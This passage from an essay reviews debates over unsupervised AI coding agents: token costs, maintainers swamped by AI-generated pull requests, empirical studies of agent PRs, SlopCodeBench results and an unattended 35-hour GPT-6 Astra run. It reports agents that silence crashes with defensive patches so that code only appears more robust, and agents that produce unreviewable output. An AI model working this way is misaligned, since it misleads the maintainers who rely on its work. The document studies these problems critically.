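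Yegge still recommends Beads, and he has built a private harness called Wheelhouse that runs many more agents than Gas Town did. He gave up only on harnesses meant for other people to reuse. He did not conclude that he should slow down or read more code, and he predicted that human code review would be finished by 2027. In November, he told Software Engineering Daily about a new problem with agents constraining themselves with rigid rules.

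### Cursor's browser

Ronacher was kinder about FastRender, a web browser that AI agents wrote for the code editor company Cursor. He found it "super impressive" that agents could get a browser going in a week. But he hoped nobody would use it or build a real browser from it, because it was "still pure slop with little oversight".

This is consistent, because a demonstration only has to show that agents can produce something that works to some degree. When a browser is released as a product, people use it to open pages from strangers and type in their passwords, so its developers also need to know how it behaves when a page is broken or malicious. Ronacher limited his verdict to "this generation of agents" and said such an approach was not ready "yet", which left open the possibility that later agents could build a usable browser.

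### Ralph and the price of tokens

Ronacher also objected to the cost of letting agents run unsupervised. He singled out Ralph, a pattern from the developer Geoffrey Huntley in which a program keeps restarting an agent from scratch to work on the same goal. He called this particularly wasteful because each restart loses the benefit of caching.

Caching matters because a model retains nothing between calls. For each new step, the harness sends it the whole conversation again, including any files the agent has read. If the beginning is unchanged, the provider can reuse its earlier work on that part and charge less for it. A restarted agent begins a new conversation, so it usually has to read the files again at full price.

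Restarting can sometimes be cheaper, however. Suppose cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. In a session with 200,000 tokens of history, that history then costs as much as 20,000 full-price tokens on every call. If a fresh session rereads 50,000 tokens, they are charged at full price on the first call, but cost only as much as 5,000 on each later one. The two sessions have cost the same after three calls, and the fresh one is cheaper after that. If the old session had only 60,000 tokens of history, it would take 45 calls for the costs to even out. Ronacher is therefore right about loops that restart often after short sessions, but less clearly right about loops that replace very long ones.

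Gas Town often restarts its agents too. Yegge advised starting a new session after every task unless the agent needed to build up knowledge for a big decision. With Beads, the agent at least doesn't have to work out what is left to do in each new session. *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town* points out that Gas Town also uses tokens on every decision, because agents make all of them.

For comparison, Ronacher cited his own port of MiniJinja, a smaller Rust version of his Jinja template engine, to Go. It took 2.2 million tokens, which he attributed to a well-prepared session with good tools and context. The port shows that a large task need not use a very large number of tokens, but there is no measurement of how many Ralph or Gas Town would have used for the same job. A port is also unusually well defined, since the agent can copy the original program and compare the results.

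Ronacher thought token prices were "almost certainly subsidized" and that discounted subscriptions might not last. At least one large discount was still available seven months later. In *Fences, not Sandboxes*, Yegge (2026) reported using tokens that would have cost $122,000 a month at the rates Anthropic charges developers for direct access. He paid about $5,000 for 21 individual subscriptions, whereas in January he had been about to buy his third.

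Yegge was therefore paying about a twenty-fourth of the list price. This confirms that heavy subscribers get a steep discount, but it does not show that Anthropic sells tokens below cost, because list prices may include a large profit and light users may subsidize heavy ones. It also supports Ronacher's doubt about whether such methods are affordable without the discount. Yegge wrote that no sensible finance chief would let an employee spend $120,000 a month at full price, and he expected his way of working to take another year to make economic sense for most people.

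## Unreviewed code: the burden on maintainers and the quality of the result

An agent can produce a change much faster than a person can check it. In *Agent Psychosis*, Ronacher complains about pull requests that take a minute to generate and an hour to review. Writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, which limited how many changes reached a maintainer.

Suppose a hypothetical project gets ten such requests a day, which take their senders ten minutes in total to produce and would take the maintainer ten hours to review. If the maintainer has time for only four a day, the queue grows by six a day and reaches 180 after 30 days. Clearing it would take another 45 days even if no new requests came in, and by then the project's code may have changed so much that many of them no longer fit.

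Ronacher says that careful and careless work look the same, which makes it hard for a maintainer to review only the promising contributions. He can usually tell when someone has prompted an agent very differently from how he would, but it takes him minutes. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) names "superficial competence" and "asymmetric effort" as typical properties of slop.

Software may be able to help maintainers sort pull requests. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) describes models that predict whether a project will accept a request, using only what is known when it arrives. They scored above 0.95 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. The clarity of the text was among the strongest signals. But a high score is easier to get when projects accept most requests, and an accepted change is not always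 a good one. The models were also much worse at predicting how much review a request would need.

Senders who meant to help see none of this, and may be hurt or angry when a maintainer rejects a change that their agent had praised. Ronacher has sent careless requests himself.

Maintainers also lose the pleasure of helping newcomers. Some of those quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) said that a newcomer's mistakes used to show them what the person had misunderstood, so they could help. One said reviewing now felt like "free work for robots to validate their code". Another project had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years.

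### Studies of pull requests

For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for pull requests that maintainers had called slop, using words such as "slop" or "ai spam" in titles and labels. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May, and was still 335 in July.

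Maintainers usually dealt with these requests quickly. The median request changed 37 lines and drew one comment. Unmerged requests were closed after a median of about six hours, most of which was presumably waiting. Ronacher's estimate of an hour therefore fits a plausible request that needs a proper review better than one a maintainer can reject at a glance. Only 14% of the senders disclosed at the start that they had used AI.

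Only 4% of senders protested, so the agitated contributor Ronacher describes is uncommon, at least in public. Others may have been hurt but said nothing, or may not have cared.

Maintainers merged under 1% of the requests, but this is weak evidence about AI contributions in general, because the study only included requests that maintainers had already called slop. The label also doesn't always mean the code was bad. Click, a toolkit Ronacher created for command-line programs, accounts for 291 of the requests, and its maintainers turned down at least one because the project bans generative AI. Across the sample, maintainers gave no reason for 439 requests, and for 117 their only reason was that the request looked AI-generated. The total is a minimum, since many maintainers close bad requests without calling them slop.

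Agents' pull requests as a whole do much better. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,799 pull requests that five coding agents submitted and humans commented on. Projects merged 63% of them. The researchers read 717 in detail. Of the rejected ones, 36% had clearly failed on technical grounds, for example by breaking tests. Another 31% were rejected for practical reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason for rejection.

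This is good evidence against treating all agent-written changes as slop, though the requests were collected in 2025, when agents were weaker. But 79% of the merged requests that the researchers read showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. Either the code was fine as it stood or nobody reviewed it carefully, and the records don't show which. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites another study in which 61% of agent pull requests had no record of human review.

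### Throttling the inflow or giving in

Ronacher returned to the growing queue of pull requests in *The Final Bottleneck* (February 2026). His example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that uses Pi. OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests. When work arrives faster than people can handle it, a bigger queue only postpones the failure. He compared the situation to a Starbucks swamped by mobile orders, where customers can't tell how many orders are ahead of theirs.

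He saw two ways for a project to respond. It can limit contributions, as Pi does by closing requests from people it doesn't yet trust and by sometimes accepting none. Or it can give in and speed up every step after the code is written, too. Machines would then turn customers' complaints into changes and review each other's work overnight, and people would approve the results in the morning without really checking them.

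Ronacher finds this unappealing and argues that it wouldn't remove the human bottleneck anyway. "I was the bottleneck all along," he writes. He reasons that machines that aren't sentient cannot carry responsibility, so a person has to answer for the software. That person needs to understand it, and can only understand so much.

The argument depends on whether being accountable for code requires understanding it. Ronacher describes how industrial weavers stopped being responsible for bad cloth because the factory took responsibility and replaced it. A software company could likewise accept liability for code that none of its staff had read. Ronacher considers this, but says it is not clear how it would happen. Replacement also works less well for software than for cloth when the software has leaked its users' passwords, because a new version does not undo the leak.

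### Limits on contributions

Pi throttles contributions by automatically closing every issue and pull request from a new contributor. The maintainers then reopen the ones they want or approve the contributor. In *Building Pi With Pi*, from May 2026, Ronacher counted 3,145 issues and pull requests from outsiders over 90 days, of which the tracker had automatically closed 2,504. The maintainers eventually merged 60 of the 714 pull requests closed this way, or about 8%.

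Ronacher thought most of the submissions were bad, and said some people had not realised that their agents had sent them. But the filter also blocked at least 60 useful changes, which someone had to find by going through the closed requests. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that other projects limit how many requests each person can send, require prior approval or accept none. It warns that such rules may also hinder legitimate contributors. Pi's rule allows people to write code with AI but not to submit slop "without understanding it".

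Some projects would rather receive a contributor's prompt than their code. Ronacher explains that a prompt shows more clearly what the person wanted, and that maintainers trust an agent more if they run it themselves. However, the maintainer then pays for the tokens and still has to review the resulting code.

Ronacher wants bug reports to contain only what the person observed: the command they ran, what they expected, what happened instead and the exact error. This is partly because Pi's developers give the reports to their own agents. If the sender's agent has added a confident but wrong diagnosis, the developers' agents tend to treat it as evidence and look in the wrong place. The developers instruct them to distrust any analysis in the report and check for themselves, but this doesn't fully work.

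AI-written explanations can also cause trouble within a team. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the software engineer Kenton Varda, who had banned his team from using AI-written change descriptions. Varda said they repeated details he could see in the code and left out the broader explanation he needed.

### How small fixes make code worse

Code can also get worse without pull requests from strangers. In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher describes harness loops, in which software outside the agent decides whether the agent is finished or must continue. He had not had much success with them for code he cared about. He thinks models respond to each failure by adding a defence where it appeared, when the better fix is often elsewhere.

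In his example from *Building Pi With Pi*, a session log, the file in which Pi records a conversation, is damaged and crashes the code that reads it. An agent will often change that code to accept damaged logs. It may then add a fallback, code to convert old files, extra debugging output and tests for all of it. Each addition is reasonable by itself. But Pi should never write a damaged log, so the right repair is to find out how it wrote one and make that impossible.

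The agent's repair stops the crash that revealed the bug but doesn't stop the bug from damaging the logs. The next programmer or agent sees code for handling damaged logs, assumes that damaged logs are normal, and adds similar defences to other parts of the program. A harness loop can repeat this many times before anyone looks at the code. Ronacher says the system then becomes less understandable "while appearing more robust".

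In March, Pi's creator had made a related argument about speed in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (Zechner, 2026). Zechner accepts that people make the same kinds of mistakes as agents, but people eventually learn from theirs and can only write so much in a day. They also suffer from working in bad code, so at some point they clean it up. A group of agents can add 20,000 lines in a few hours without any of these checks, and the owner notices the problems only when a new feature won't fit or an update deletes someone's data.

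In a hypothetical example, a programmer who writes 100 lines a day with one flaw per 1,000 lines adds a flaw every ten days. Agents writing 20,000 lines a day at the same flaw rate add 20 flaws a day, and at a tenth of that rate they would still add two. Better models therefore don't remove the problem if people use them to write correspondingly more code.

Zechner adds that agents have trouble repairing the mess. Before changing anything, an agent has to search for the relevant code, and the larger the codebase, the more it misses. It then duplicates existing code, which makes the next search harder. He advises people to limit the code they generate with agents each day to what they can review, and to write the main structure of a program by hand. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal.

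*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of decline directly. It gave agents 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent received a new requirement and had to extend its existing code without access to the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent first built a search tool for Python files and later had to make it support five other languages.

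The researchers measured how much of the code was redundant and how much of its complexity was concentrated in a few functions. For the second measure, they weighted each function by the number of independent paths through it, multiplied by the square root of its length, and calculated the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. This share rose during 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 Python projects used as a human baseline. Redundancy rose in 75.5% of runs. In one model's code, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages.

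Telling the agents to avoid slop made their initial code cleaner, but on average it then got worse at about the same rate. The comparison with human projects is imperfect because the agents were building small programs from nothing, while many of the human projects were already established. Nobody reviewed the agents' code between stages, so the test supports Ronacher and Zechner on unsupervised work but doesn't show what happens when a person intervenes.

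### Where loops work and why opting out is hard

Ronacher accepts loops for some tasks. He says they work astonishingly well for porting, where an agent translates an existing program into another language, as in his own MiniJinja port. They also suit performance experiments, because the agent can try an idea, measure it and throw it away. Another suitable task is security scanning, which produces a list of possible weaknesses. These tasks either transform existing code or produce something nobody needs to maintain.

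A measurable goal helps but doesn't guarantee good code. Zechner points out that an agent trying to make a program start faster will ignore whatever the measurement leaves out, possibly including whether the program still works correctly. He recommends taking the good ideas from such an experiment and finishing the work properly.

Ronacher suspects that developers who dislike loops won't be able to avoid them. Attackers and security researchers can run them against anyone's software, and the resulting reports mix real weaknesses with noise. His example is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. As far as he knew, AI played little part in curl's own development, but its maintainers were overwhelmed by security reports, most of them AI-generated. In January, the project had already ended its bug-bounty programme, which paid for security reports. Ronacher also expects competition to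 push people towards loops, since a five-person company using them might outbuild a company of fifty.

The security argument is convincing for reading reports but much less so for writing code. A project can have agents reproduce bugs while people write the fixes, and Ronacher accepts that defenders may need loops only for reproducing bugs. Pi's developers similarly run several agents in parallel to investigate bug reports, then go through the findings one at a time. The argument from competition applies to writing code, but only if customers accept lower quality, which he thinks many will.

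### Thirty-five hours with Astra

In September, Ronacher tried the fully hands-off approach with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He gave it a single prompt to extend Python with stricter rules about where a variable is visible and with virtual threads, a lightweight way to run many tasks at once. The model organised the work itself, kept notes and started other agents to help. He switched it off after 35 hours. By then it had made 79 commits (saved sets of changes) and added a net 75,000 lines, at a cost of about $1,200 at list prices. His post gives the token count as around 4 billion in one place and around 1 billion in another, without explaining the difference.

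By his account, the run produced nothing of value and taught him nothing about how to do such a run better. The plan in its notes became unwieldy, with task names going from 1, 2 and 3 to ones like "8b2c2b3". The agents had written a test helper function that selected operations by unexplained numbers, and other code had begun to depend on it shortly before he stopped the run. A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour would have needed 150 hours to read everything.

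Much of the code also put several statements on one line. Ronacher suspects that OpenAI's training rewards short code in the throwaway commands agents run, and that the model then writes code meant to last in the same way. Two of the tests used 10% fewer tokens in this form than with normal formatting. That fits his explanation, but he has no direct knowledge of how OpenAI trained the model.

This was a single run that he had deliberately set up loosely, and he called prompting a model this way "stupid". Similar earlier experiments had usually been shorter and produced imperfect but digestible software, so the result may reflect this model or this very hard task more than unattended agents in general. But he saw the same habits when using Astra for ordinary programming. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which he had not tested in that post.

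GPT-6 Astra also does comparatively well on Orlanski's test. On the current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, it passes the highest share of stages under the strictest rule, though only 16.3%, and writes the least redundant code of any model listed. These results are compatible with Ronacher's complaint about code too compressed to read, and they show how a model can improve on a standard measure of slop and still write code that an experienced programmer can't follow.

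### Code that only agents read

Ronacher calls much of Astra's code "objectively bad", but adds that he is judging it by human standards and that it might be good code for a project that only agents write and maintain. Human programmers need clear names and spacing, but an agent may not, and these add tokens that it has to process.

Some experienced programmers already think people don't need to read the code. *PR review when everyone has LLMs* (2026) says antirez, the creator of the Redis database, has argued this, though its author still thinks developers need some connection to the code. Willison, who is somewhere in between, said in May that he trusted Claude Code to build a simple, familiar kind of web service correctly and was not reviewing that code, but felt guilty about using it in production.

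The objection is stronger for formatting than for structure. Duplicated functions and unnecessary defensive code also get in the way of agents, which have to find the right code before they can change it. In tests by Orlanski and colleagues, agents got the basic features right in 65% of stages at the start of a problem but 36% at the end, while the average cost of a stage more than doubled. Later stages may have been harder, so messy code is only a possible cause. But the agents were working entirely on code written by agents, and they had trouble extending it.

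Code that only agents can maintain also makes its owners dependent on the models. Ronacher asks what happens if prices rise too far or a trade restriction cuts off access to the best ones. Models that a company can download and run itself would reduce that risk, if they were good enough to maintain code written by a stronger model.
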